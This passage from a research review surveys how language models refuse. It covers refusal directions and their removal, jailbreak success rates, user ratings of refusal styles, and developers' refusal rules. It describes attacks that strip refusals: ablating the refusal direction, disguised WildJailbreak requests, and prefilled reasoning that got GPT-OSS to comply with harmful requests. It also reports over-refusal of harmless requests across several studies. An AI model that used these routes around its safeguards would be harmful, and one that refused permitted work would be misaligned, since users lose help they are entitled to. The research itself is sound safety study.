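Labunets trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, stopping once it refused at least 60 per cent of them. The refusals came from a prepared list, so they could not give reasons specific to each question. The number of different first tokens in the refusals ranged from 1 to 16. With more varied first tokens, the refusal signal spread over more directions, and removing a single direction eliminated fewer refusals.

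This small experiment used one small model and did not test an attacker who removes several directions. Labunets doubts that variety alone would be a complete defence. Still, the experiment suggests that varied wording could explain the extended-refusal result, with the ethical justification having no effect. To rule that out, Abu Shairah and colleagues would have needed to train a version on the same requests with short refusals and varied openings. Variety may also weaken refusals, since varied apologies made two of the models that Kim and Kim trained comply with plainly harmful requests more often.

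### Plain, reasoned and preference training

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* offers a closer comparison because its three versions of each model started from the same base model. The first learned from ordinary example replies. The second learned from the same kind of examples, but with reasoning by GPT-4o before each decision, much like the reason-first methods described earlier. Both used 16,000 ordinary and 4,000 safety prompts. The third used preference tuning on a different set of 11,179 prompts, so its results are harder to compare.

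The table gives attack success on two collections of harmful requests, many of them disguised, and over-refusal on XSTest. Lower is better throughout.

| Model | Training | WildJailbreak attacks | StrongREJECT attacks | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain | 47.8% | 34.3% | 59.6% |
| | Reasoning | 45.3% | 6.7% | 42.8% |
| | Preference | 21.8% | 1.2% | 34.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Plain | 44.2% | 31.0% | 36.0% |
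| | Reasoning | 38.6% | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| | Preference | 3.4% | 0.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | Plain | 35.3% | 7.4% | 62.4% |
| | Reasoning | 36.6% | 4.3% | 24.0% |
| | Preference | 18.8% | 3.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning reduced over-refusal in all three models but did little against WildJailbreak's attacks. Preference tuning worked much better against those attacks. In one WildJailbreak example, the Llama model classified a request for coded misinformation as creative writing in its reasoning, then wrote the posts.

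The researchers then compared refusal directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In every model, the directions from plain and preference training were closer to each other than to the direction from reasoning training. In Llama and Qwen, the direction also grew gradually through the layers after reasoning training, whereas after plain training it peaked in the middle layers. Reasoning training therefore seems to make models refuse through a different internal process.

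That route is not necessarily spread over more of the model. To see which parts of a model mattered, the researchers replaced the activations of one part during a harmful request with those from a harmless one. A score of 1 means the swap fully switched the model's first token from refusing to complying. In the reasoning-trained Llama, a single block in layer 31 scored 0.90. In Gemma, the effect was spread fairly evenly over many parts after plain and preference training, but unevenly after reasoning training.

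Adding the refusal direction at chosen layers cut the success rate of attacks on the reasoning-trained Gemma from 36.0 to 17.2 per cent, but on the plain version only from 43.2 to 35.2. The reasoning-trained Qwen hardly changed. On plain Qwen, the attack success rate fell from 32.8 to 5.6 per cent, but the model's score on general knowledge questions also fell, from 59 to 30. No training method produced a model whose refusals were at once spread out, separate from its general ability and easy to correct with small edits.

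The study did not compare how well the three versions withstand tampering. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) removed the refusal direction from four reasoning models, and all four complied with more harmful requests. The researchers concluded that refusal is harder to separate from general ability in these models than in ordinary chat models. Reasoning may therefore make tampering more damaging to a model's general ability, but it does not prevent tampering.

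### Refusal triggers

Xue and colleagues studied which parts of a request cause a model to refuse. Their Llama 3 model learned to refuse cleaned-up versions of harmful requests, which they call refusal triggers. To make these, they had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful request and then remove the harm, and they repeated the process if GPT-4o would not answer the result. For example, a request for the steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for the steps to open one and retrieve documents legally.

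They then had GPT-4o rewrite the triggers in three stages, each moving further from the originals. Rewording alone hardly changed how often the safety-trained model refused them, but the refusal rate fell from 71 to 64 per cent when GPT-4o could also drop one detail, and to 45 per cent when it could drop any number. At the last stage, the filing-cabinet request had become a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office.

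In a second measurement, Xue and colleagues took the activations at the last token of each everyday question in a test set and found the 5 to 20 triggers with the highest cosine similarity, averaged over layer 15 and above. The questions the model refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. The model was a Llama 2 model trained only on refusals, which is an extreme case. The measure may reflect shared grammar as well as shared meaning, since both sets contain many commands.

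Xue and colleagues' remedy, training the model to answer the triggers, works best when the harmless examples stay close to the harmful ones. With looser versions of the triggers, the model refused 55 to 60 per cent of everyday questions, compared with 21 per cent with the originals, though it resisted attacks slightly better. In that experiment, refusal rates with the remedy were at or above their level before safety training on every test, although they write that the remedy brings refusals below that level. On the hardest look-alikes, the Llama 3 model refused 59 per cent with the remedy, compared with 17 per cent before any safety training.

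Request-specific reasons could complement the remedy. When a refusal to make a fake testimonial mentions deceived customers, it connects refusing with deception, whereas a bare refusal connects refusing just as much with the words "create a video". Xue and colleagues did not vary the refusals, so the best evidence for this is still Kim and Kim's measurements of which words influence a reply's first token.

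### Harm and moral understanding

Reblitz-Richardson asked how much of a model's moral understanding affects its refusals. The main experiment used OLMo-3-7B-Instruct because its developers also released intermediate versions from training. The model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its weak precursor in the base model. The directions that distinguish moral from neutral text form during pretraining, and they remained after fine-tuning with a single rotation of about 40 degrees.

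The experiment used 42 pairs of similar requests, one immoral and one moral, such as planning to embezzle an employer's money and planning to manage it honestly. Reblitz-Richardson copied part of the activations from one request into the other, along a growing number of moral directions, and measured how much the model's signals for refusal and for moral judgement changed. The table gives each change as a share of the change from copying all the activations.

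| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral judgement | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Refusal | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Moral judgement kept changing as more directions were included, but refusal levelled off at about a quarter. A single direction for harmfulness moved refusal by 0.33, at least as much as all 16 moral directions. In this model, refusal seems to depend on a narrow signal that something is harmful, and little on most of what the model has learned about right and wrong. Consistent with this, removing the refusal direction ended the model's refusals but left its accuracy at moral judgement about the same.

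With only 42 pairs, the size of the gap is uncertain, and one estimate's 95 per cent interval includes zero. OLMo-3 also refuses weakly, declining only about 17 per cent of the most harmful requests in one test. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, the moral directions moved refusals by 0.85 and moral judgements by 0.79, and removing the refusal direction cut the model's accuracy at moral judgement from 75 to 60 per cent. Qwen2.5 7B fell in between, with too few pairs for a firm conclusion.

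### A wider link or a longer reply

Reblitz-Richardson suggests training models so that refusal draws on more of the moral directions, but leaves open whether this would make refusal more robust. Explained refusals are a plausible way to do this, because learning to predict the reasons may change how the model decides to refuse. But when the reason comes after the apology, as in the yoga reply, the opening words need not depend on it.

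In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, reasoning training altered the refusal direction in all three models, which is the best evidence for a deeper change. But that training put the reasons before the refusal, and a different direction doesn't necessarily draw on more of the model's moral understanding. The contrast between Llama and OLMo-3 doesn't help answer the question either, because their developers trained them on different data and in different ways.

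Repeating the copying experiment on the models that Kim and Kim trained with bare and explained refusals would directly test whether explanations widen the link or only lengthen the reply. If they widen the link, refusal should keep responding as more moral directions are copied. If they only lengthen the reply, refusal should level off at the same point as after training on bare refusals. No published study appears to have run this test.

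When refusal does depend on reasons, false reasons can change the model's decision. Reblitz-Richardson also tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, by writing the beginning of its reasoning for it. An argument that the request was harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests. An argument that the request was innocent made it comply with 6 out of 10 harmful requests it had previously refused, and with 5 out of 10 when the test was repeated.

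## Experiments on how users judge refusals

A model trained on explained refusals will explain its refusals to users, so developers also need to know how people react to explained refusals. Researchers usually test this by showing people different replies to the same request and asking for ratings. People prefer a refusal with a reason to a bare one, but they care much more about getting some help. Interviews suggest that people value a reason less if it sounds like criticism of them.

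### Four styles of denial

*As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment comparing four ways for a chatbot to deny a request. The baseline was a brief denial with no reason. A factual denial added a fact explaining the refusal, an opinionated one added a view on why the request was unsuitable, and a diverting one pointed the user to something else. One study tested requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and a second tested those that a policy ruled out.

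Participants found the brief denials significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style. Bare refusals therefore did badly, but the experiment provides little evidence about how people react to refusals of harmful requests in particular, or about how much of the benefit comes from giving a reason and how much from offering something else.

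### Five replies to the same question

Zheng and colleagues adapted three of these styles for a larger experiment, in which 480 people gave 3,840 sets of ratings. They had GPT-4o generate innocent-sounding questions, each with a benign and a malicious motive, and chose 20 of them after human annotators checked the motives. For example, a person who asks how to make fire without matches might be preparing for a camping trip or planning to destroy evidence of a crime. GPT-4o wrote five replies to each question in advance: a bare refusal, an explained refusal, a redirection (which declines and offers related information), a partial answer and a full answer.

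Each participant used four chatbots, one for each kind of risk: dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, one with a benign motive and one with a malicious motive. For one group, the chatbots answered the benign questions in full and refused the malicious ones. For the other group, they did the reverse. Every participant saw four full answers and one refusal of each kind, with the partial answer counted as a refusal. Each kind of refusal therefore received 480 sets of ratings.

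The table gives the average rating of full answers on a scale from 1 to 7, and the difference from that average for each other kind of reply. For frustration and disturbance, higher scores are worse.

| Rating | Full answer | Bare refusal | Explained refusal | Redirection | Partial answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 5.38 | −3.68 | −3.08 | −2.79 | −1.42 |
| Satisfaction | 5.52 | −3.45 | −2.68 | −2.74 | −1.41 |
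| Willingness to use again | 5.49 | −2.98 | −2.19 | −2.25 | −1.21 |
| Transparency | 5.35 | −2.63 | −1.10 | −1.77 | −0.94 |
| Ethical appropriateness | 5.96 | −2.36 | −1.45 | −1.71 | −0.62 |
| Frustration | 2.30 | +2.85 | +2.31 | +2.27 | +1.11 |
| Disturbance | 1.88 | +1.58 | +1.20 | +1.10 | +0.26 |

Bare refusals did worst on every measure. Adding a reason recovered 1.53 of the 2.63 points they lost on transparency (58 per cent) but only 0.60 of the 3.68 points they lost on helpfulness (16 per cent). This makes sense because a reason tells people why they got no answer but still leaves them without one. Explained refusals scored 0.67 points higher than redirection on transparency and slightly lower on helpfulness. The two were close on most other measures.

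Partial answers lost less than half as many points as bare refusals on every measure. Participants rated them slightly more transparent than explained refusals, although Zheng and colleagues had told GPT-4o to make the partial answers vague and never to mention that it was withholding anything. Explained refusals are more open than that, so the transparency rating seems to measure a general impression of openness, which a vague but friendly reply can create.

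The explained refusals may also have been weaker than they could be. GPT-4o's instructions included an example with a generic reason, that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities". GPT-4o was told not to copy the wording, but if it gave similar reasons, the ratings may understate the value of reasons specific to the request.

### Benign and malicious motives

The motive that Zheng and colleagues assigned made little difference to the ratings. It explained 0.04 per cent of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the type of reply explained about 22 per cent. How well a reply matched the participant's expectations predicted most ratings more strongly, but participants reported the match in the same survey, so people who liked a reply may have given it high marks for everything.

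Zheng and colleagues also conclude that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals than people with benign ones. Their regression can't establish this because, in their design, the motive and the type of reply together determine whether the refusal was deserved, so the effects of the three can't be separated. Only the totals for each combination of motive and reply type are meaningful.

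Compared with a benign question answered in full, a bare refusal raised frustration by 3.27 points when the motive was benign (2.58 for the bare refusal plus 0.69 for treatment that didn't fit the motive). When the motive was malicious, it raised frustration by 2.78 points (2.58 for the bare refusal, minus 0.34 for the malicious motive, plus 0.54 for the combination of the two). Explained refusals raised frustration by 2.66 points for benign motives and 2.32 for malicious ones. People with benign motives were more frustrated by both kinds of refusal, and giving a reason reduced frustration by a similar amount in both groups.

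The same method shows that participants approved of answering malicious questions. They rated a full answer to a malicious question only 0.31 points less ethically appropriate than a full answer to a benign one. An explained refusal of a malicious question scored 1.28 points lower than the full answer to a benign question, and a bare refusal scored 1.97 points lower. Training a model to maximize these ratings would teach it to answer malicious questions.

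However, the questions themselves were harmless. One was "How do vaccines work?", and the person with the malicious motive planned to give a speech claiming that vaccines don't work. An accurate explanation would hardly help with the speech, and Zheng and colleagues had checked that none of the replies contained harmful content. Their results are therefore a better guide to how users judge needless refusals than to how they judge refusals of dangerous requests. Someone refused bomb-making instructions might rate the refusal differently, and so might an onlooker.

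Participants were also role-playing a motive they hadn't chosen, and they had no real need for the answer. Zheng and colleagues couldn't confirm that they stayed in character. Preferences recorded in real use avoid this problem. All the participants lived in the United States, and each exchange ended after one reply. Users might rate partial answers lower in a longer conversation, because they could ask for the missing details and discover that the model was withholding them. Partial answers can also reveal too much, which these ratings don't measure.

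### What reward models prefer

Ratings like these influence a model only if its training rewards the replies that people like. In reinforcement learning, the reward often comes from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which replies are better. Zheng and colleagues had five widely used reward models and GPT-4o score the replies from their study. These models often ranked partial answers below every other kind of refusal, although people had ranked them highest.

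When the prompt included a malicious motive, several reward models ranked bare refusals first. For innocent-sounding questions, a malicious motive switched most reward models from favoring full and partial answers to favoring bare and explained refusals. But two models ranked full answers first even for questions that sounded openly harmful, whatever the motive.

Nine chat models that Zheng and colleagues tested also gave partial answers less often than other kinds of refusal. Reward models may be part of the cause. If a developer fine-tuned a model on carefully written explanations and then used a reward model that gave bare refusals higher scores, reinforcement learning could undo much of the fine-tuning. Higher scores for clear refusals can be reasonable when the user has stated a malicious purpose, since reward models are meant to measure safety as well as user satisfaction. But a developer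 who wants explained refusals needs to check that the reward model doesn't penalize them.

### A short, neutral reason

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested the effect of a reason more cleanly by adding a few words to an otherwise identical refusal. Their refusals concerned lack of knowledge rather than harm. The bare version was "I'm unable to answer that question", and the explained version added that the system had found either too little relevant information or conflicting information. Neither reason included criticism of the user.

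Each of the 599 participants, all in the United States, saw 18 questions with pre-written replies. In the refusal groups, either two or four of the replies were refusals, and the rest were a mix of correct and false answers. The table shows average satisfaction with the refusals on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Refusals among 18 replies | Bare | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

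Giving a reason clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were more common, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. People may have lost patience with refusals, or the reasons may have become less effective with repetition, since participants who saw four refusals saw each of the two reasons twice. If repetition was the cause, stock reasons could lose their effect as stock apologies do, which would favour request-specific reasons. Nahar and colleagues did not vary the wording enough to tell which explanation is right.

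Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with any kind of refusal, including explained ones, although they rated them as less accurate than correct answers. Satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to when a model should refuse, whether because it doesn't know the answer or because answering could cause harm. It is more useful for choosing between two refusals.

### Giving a reason and judging the user

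Whether a refusal gives a reason is separate from whether it judges the user. The table shows four example replies to someone who wants to make counterfeit money.

| | Doesn't judge the user | Judges the user |
|---|---|---|
| **No reason** | I can't help with that. | I can't help with that, and you should know better than to ask. |
| **Reason** | I can't help with that. A shopkeeper who accepts a fake note bears the loss. | I can't help with that. Only a dishonest person would leave a shopkeeper with the loss. |

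Many experiments on explained refusals don't separate the reason from the scolding, so a poor rating could reflect either. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) come closer in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, with a coding scheme that records the kind of reason a refusal gives separately from features of its wording, such as an apology, sympathy or a negative stance towards the request. They applied it to the replies of 16 models to 200 harmful requests, using GPT-5.5 as the coder after checking it against human coders.

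Of the refusals, 70 per cent included an ethical or legal reason, 23 per cent included no reason, 6 per cent cited the model's own rules and 1 per cent cited an inability to help. Whether a refusal cites rules or ethics affects whether the system seems to be at fault, as in "My guidelines don't allow this", or the request does, as in "This would hurt people".

About 40 per cent of refusals of requests about suicide and self-harm took a negative stance, even though clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. However, the scheme counts a reply as negative if it calls the requested act harmful or illegal, even if it passes no judgement on the user's character, as in "Printing counterfeit money is a crime". Some of the 40 per cent may only have said that self-harm is dangerous.

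A kindly worded refusal can also imply a judgement of the user. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, one model refused and advised the user to see a mental health professional about any thoughts of harming others. Li, Wang and colleagues coded this as sympathy but point out that it treats the user as ill or dangerous. Zappavigna (2025) analysed the language of chatbot refusals in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’* and found that they tend to regulate the user's morals despite opening with an apology. Neither study asked users how they felt about the refusals.

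For *Beyond Compliance*, Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 creative writers about chatbot refusals. The writers made ordinary requests about their own work, such as drafting a plot outline, and a chatbot refused them all. Every refusal included an opinionated reason (that relying on AI for this was inappropriate), a factual one (that an AI lacks human experience) and some alternative activities. The tone varied between standard, humorous, romantic, inspirational and critical. In the critical tone, the chatbot accused one writer of "narrative laziness".

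Whether writers felt lectured by an opinionated reason depended on what they wanted from the chatbot. Those who saw it as a tool preferred factual reasons, which one called "humbler", and some heard the opinionated ones as "scolding". Those who wanted a sympathetic collaborator sometimes found opinionated reasons "caring" because they were about good writing practice, but found criticism of themselves too personal. A third group liked being provoked and took the criticism as a challenge.

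These interviews support the distinction between judging an act and judging a person, but they can't show how common each reaction is. The requests were harmless, and the writers had agreed to discuss a chatbot that refused them. Every version gave reasons, so the study can't show whether a critical tone is worse with or without a reason. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) varied the style of a chatbot's feedback on people's behaviour and found a trade-off between keeping people engaged and avoiding reactance, the urge to resist pressure. However, that chatbot was not refusing requests.

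No published experiment appears to have tested all four cells of the table on refusals of harmful requests. Researchers could do so by writing four replies of equal length to each request and showing each participant one of them. If judgement is what annoys people, participants should rate both replies in the right-hand column poorly, with or without a reason.

### Refusals during mental health conversations

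A refusal may matter more to someone in distress who has come to rely on a chatbot. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who felt rejected when a supportive conversation suddenly gave way to a scripted message, and calls the resulting damage "abrupt refusal secondary harm."

*Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) began with a survey of 53 people in the United States, of whom 32 used chatbots for mental health support and 21 were mental health professionals. They rated the psychological impact of refusals drawn from news reports and Reddit discussions on a scale from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users' ratings averaged 3.64 and professionals' ratings averaged 4.07, so neither group saw the refusals as very harmful or very helpful overall. The cases probably lean towards bad experiences, because people are more likely to post about those.

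Tang and colleagues then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The users described plain refusals, such as "I can't talk about that", as shaming, and one felt they were "shaming and blaming us". A plain refusal contains no comment about the user, but people who get no explanation may come up with their own. One professional warned that a depressed person might conclude that even the AI didn't want to help. In this setting, users can experience a reply from the top left cell of the table as if it were from the top right.

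The same user said that redirection, where the reply quietly changes the subject, seemed gentler to newcomers, but that regular users learned to recognize the stock phrases and found it harder to tell what was going on. She preferred a plain refusal because she could at least see that something she had said had triggered it. A single-reply experiment like Zheng and colleagues' can't detect this kind of disappointment, which builds up over months of use.

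Advice to see a professional, which developers often include as a safe alternative, also got a mixed reception. When one man mentioned that alcohol affected him more as he got older, the chatbot told him to speak to a doctor. He found this infantilizing because he already knew he could. Another user, who lived near a crisis centre, was angry at first but later thought the chatbot had been right to tell him to get help. The professionals mostly supported such referrals because they considered a chatbot's own attempts at crisis care too unpredictable. Several suggested offering a choice of services rather than a single phone number.

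Users preferred refusals that put the cause in the system rather than in something they had done. One praised the companion app Replika for saying "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." Training a model on this wording would teach it to give a false reason when it declines because of a policy. The sentence would also fit any sensitive topic, and Kim and Kim found that generic reasons led to more over-refusal than request-specific ones. Another user suggested that the chatbot could say it might make mistakes and didn't want its mistakes to hurt the user. That reason doesn't blame the user either, and it is true.

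## Refusals in deployed chatbots: developers' rules and users' choices

The large AI companies write rules for how their chatbots should refuse, and publish some of them. The early rules favoured short refusals with little or no explanation, partly because the companies worried that reasons would sound preachy. Users' votes and the wording of real refusals partly support that worry, but they are mostly evidence about moral judgement and give little reason to avoid explanations in general.

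### OpenAI's early rules

OpenAI wrote in the first version of its Model Spec, published in May 2024, that the ideal refusal would cite the exact rule the model was following, without guessing at the user's intentions. In practice, citing a rule could sound accusatory or condescending, and models sometimes cited rules that didn't exist. Users had reported a model claiming it wasn't allowed to draw fruit with human features. OpenAI therefore trained its models to say "can't" with minimal detail, but admitted it wasn't happy with this because "can't" doesn't tell the user whether the model is unable or forbidden to help.

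In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Tong Mu, Alec Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to train a model to refuse in a chosen style. Their policy assigned each request a hard refusal, a soft refusal or an ordinary answer. A hard refusal is a bare refusal, with a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A soft refusal, meant for requests about self-harm, also acknowledges the user's feelings.

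They broke each description into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as that it contains an apology or that it judges the user. A language model estimated whether each statement was true, and a weighted sum of the estimates became part of the reward in reinforcement learning. Replies lost reward if they judged the user or failed to refuse a harmful request.

The method reached an F1 score of 97.1 for balancing safety against over-refusal, compared with 91.7 for a baseline trained on human feedback. The comparison tested two ways of enforcing a policy, so it doesn't show whether leaving out reasons helped. Mu and colleagues wanted written rules partly because human raters without detailed instructions had favoured replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people in other countries.

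### Current rules

OpenAI has since given refusal a smaller role. In the April 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to obey users except in categories that require "refusal or extra caution". By October, OpenAI (2025) had changed this to "refusal or safe completion", in line with the training it had adopted for GPT-5.

In the October 2025 version, OpenAI also promises ChatGPT users "transparency into the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". It provides this mainly through the Spec itself, so a user who gets a one-line refusal would have to look up the reason in a long public document. The promise is one of the Spec's "red-line principles", which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) found unchanged in the next major revision (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*).

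That revision came out on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that five values now give the document its structure. A model should be faithful to what people intend, keep harm to a minimum, be honest and transparent, respect human agency and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI has also retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants style to adapt to what people prefer. If that applies to refusals too, evidence about users' preferences now matters more to OpenAI than it did when the company prescribed the wording. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted guidance, such as a section on loving humanity, was not about style.

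The 2026 Spec also warns models against privately deciding what someone "really" wants, because this risks paternalism. The passage is about advice, but concern about paternalism also underlies the dislike of refusals that lecture. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

Anthropic set out its rules for Claude in a constitution published in January 2026, which lists lecturing or moralizing when nobody has asked for ethical guidance as a sign of overcaution. Claude should tell users when it is declining so that they can look for help elsewhere, but it need not always say why. It should not give a deliberately weakened answer while pretending to do its best, which Anthropic regards as dishonest.

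Anthropic has gone further in some of the system prompts it publishes for Claude's apps, telling Claude not to say why it was declining or what the request could lead to, on the grounds that this comes across as preachy and annoying. Claude was to suggest an alternative if it could, and otherwise keep the reply to a sentence or two. Anthropic revises these prompts often, so an instruction in one of them may not apply to later models. But this one is a clear statement of the case for bare refusals, and researchers can check whether users do react to explanations this way.

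### Votes in Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, people type a request, read replies from two models and pick the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, each with a single request and no follow-up. These users typed their own requests and weren't role-playing, unlike the participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment.

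Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier on them to sort the rest. In an ethical refusal, the model declines because of safety, law or propriety, and in a technical refusal, it declines because it lacks some ability or information, such as today's gold price. Pasch calls a reply a disclaimer if it states either kind of concern but still attempts the task. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates and leaves out ties.

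| Type of reply | Number | Won | Lost | Tied | Won, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | 33% | 31% | 52% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1,235 | 38% | 34% | 28% | 53% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5,730 | 30% | 39% | 31% | 43% |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 46% | 39% | 26% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 51% | 41% | 14% |

Ethical refusals won only 4 per cent of their comparisons with ordinary answers, technical refusals 13 per cent and ethical disclaimers 27 per cent. The disclaimers look as popular as ordinary answers in the table partly because some of them were compared with refusals.

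Pasch sorted refusals by motive, not by whether they stated it, so the results don't show whether users dislike hearing moral reasons. The paper's example of an ethical refusal is "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request", in reply to a question about hacking a computer. The 8 per cent therefore covers bare and explained refusals together, in unknown proportions.

The requests also differed. Someone who asks for the current gold price may accept that neither model can look it up, while someone who asks for an edgy joke knows that a chatbot could write one. In Pasch's regression, which controls for the models involved, the length of both replies and how the other model responded, an ethical refusal still lowers the chance of winning by about 37 points and a technical one by 21. The regression doesn't control for the subject of the request, so some of the gap may come from what people asked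 for.

The classifier correctly classified 88 per cent of the labelled replies it hadn't seen in training. But Pasch chose those replies from conversations where at least one model used a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", so the classifier may do worse on refusals that contain no such phrase.

### Length, closeness and sensitivity

Pasch then looked for features that made ethical refusals less unpopular. One was length. A refusal one standard deviation longer than another had a win rate 9 points higher. Pasch takes this as a sign that users appreciate explanations and alternatives, and recommends that developers provide them.

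Longer replies of every kind tend to win in Chatbot Arena, though. Across all replies in the study, one extra standard deviation of length was associated with a gain of 7.9 points. The 9-point estimate for ethical refusals has a standard error of 2.9 points, so it is statistically indistinguishable from that figure. Users may simply favour length in refusals as they do elsewhere. The gain for refusals is also probably smaller than 9 points in practice, because Pasch seems to have measured the standard deviation over all replies, and refusals vary much less in length than ordinary answers do.

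A refusal's similarity to the request is better evidence of whether people value reasons. Pasch measured this similarity by using a language model to turn each request and reply into lists of numbers. A refusal that discusses the subject scores higher than a stock apology. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity was associated with a gain of 1.6 points, compared with 0.6 points across all replies. Among technical refusals the gain was 2.5 points, while length made no significant difference. These results are consistent with people preferring request-specific reasons to generic ones, but the effect is small, and a refusal can score high just by repeating the request's words.

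Pasch ran every request that had drawn an ethical refusal through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags sexual, violent, hateful and illegal content. Refusals of flagged requests won 11 per cent of the time and lost 43 per cent, while refusals of unflagged requests won 7 per cent and lost 55 per cent. Users were most tolerant of refusals when the request was for something illegal, with 15 per cent winning and 51 per cent tying, and least tolerant when it involved violent and sexual content, with 5 per cent winning.

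Pasch concludes that people accept a refusal more readily when the request is clearly improper. That may be right, but flagged requests are also the ones that both models are likely to refuse, and a tie is the natural vote between two refusals. The published rates for flagged and unflagged requests don't separate these votes from votes between a refusal and an answer.

The tool left 70 per cent of the refused requests unflagged, including jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Some of these may have been harmful, but many were probably harmless, so the low win rate largely reflects voters' dislike of over-refusal. The models are also old, and the voters chose to visit a site for testing chatbots, where some people presumably type risky requests just to see which model will answer.

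### How refusals have changed

The votes show which reply people preferred, but not what they disliked about the other. Studies of how refusals are worded help explain this. In the refusals that Zappavigna analysed, chatbots moralized by telling users what was "important" and what was "not appropriate". The opening apology has since mostly disappeared from the refusals of the leading American models, but the moralizing has remained.

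In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologized in more than 90 per cent of their refusals, while those from early 2026 apologized in 0 to 4 per cent. Across all 16 models, 90 per cent of refusals were explicit, and none contained a hedge.

The kind of reason varied greatly between models. GPT-4o gave no reason in 92 per cent of its refusals, and two Llama 3.1 models gave none in 68 and 77 per cent. Most of the others mainly gave ethical or legal reasons, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 92 per cent of its refusals. Li and colleagues suggest that the bare refusals come from cruder safety training in older models. Age can't be the whole explanation, because Claude Opus 3 came out before all three and already mainly gave ethical or legal reasons. GPT-4o's bare refusals are what one would expect from a developer that rewarded a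 brief apology and a statement of inability. OpenAI's later models moved towards moral evaluation and offers of other help after the company changed both its rules and its training, but the study can't show which change was responsible.

Claude Opus 4.6 seems to do what the system prompts in Anthropic's consumer apps have told Claude to avoid, but Li and colleagues sent their requests through a service for software developers, where those prompts don't apply. Their results are therefore closer to the style the model learned in training, which a system prompt can change. Their category of ethical reasons also includes plain statements that something is illegal or dangerous, so a high share of refusals in that category doesn't mean that Claude breaks its constitution's rule on moralizing.

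Only 3 per cent of refusals began with material specific to the request before declining. The visible reason nearly always comes after the decision, as it does in most training data. Hidden reasoning hardly changed the wording. In four pairs of the same model with and without it, the features of wording differed by 2 points on average. One of the four, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, gave fewer bare refusals when it reasoned first (9 per cent compared with 18).

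Models offered to help with something else in 55 per cent of refusals and went on to provide some alternative help in 39 per cent. In another 2 per cent of all cases, a provider's filter blocked the request and the user got an error message, which Li and colleagues call a maximally bare refusal.

GPT-5.5 and human coders agreed on the kind of reason given in 94 per cent of 77 refusals. Agreement was lower on subtler features, such as whether a reply presents its alternative as morally better (81 per cent). When Claude Opus 4.8 repeated the coding, it found only 6 of the 20 replies that people had identified as doing this. The figures for apologies and kinds of reason are therefore much more reliable than any figure for how preachy a refusal sounds.

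### Refusals designed to support the user

Developers could also ask for refusals that try to help the person behind the request. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) designed such refusals for requests about suicide and self-harm, sexual crimes, drugs, weapons and violence. Each response combines a clear but supportive refusal, a brief step the person can take to calm down or reflect, a referral to outside help, and a short supportive closing. The steps come from methods counsellors use, such as psychological first aid.

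They tried two ways of getting a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to refuse like this. One was a long system prompt that set out the method with examples and helpline numbers. The other was fine-tuning on 7,019 harmful requests paired with the new refusals. The table gives the results on 500 other requests about the same five subjects.

| Measure | Short standard prompt | Long supportive prompt | Fine-tuned, short prompt |
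|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 90.6% | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Refers the user to outside help | 64.8% | 95.2% | 99.8% |
| Uses a psychological method (1 to 5) | 3.38 | 4.56 | 3.86 |
| Relevant to the request (1 to 5) | 3.90 | 4.52 | 3.37 |
| Overall (0 to 100) | 71.9 | 92.0 | 82.7 |

The prompt raised every score, and fine-tuning raised all of them except relevance. Barmina and colleagues read the weak replies and found a crisis template applied to almost anything. The fine-tuned model treated some factual questions as emergencies and mistook some victims and witnesses for people planning violence, so people who needed practical guidance got moral reflection instead.

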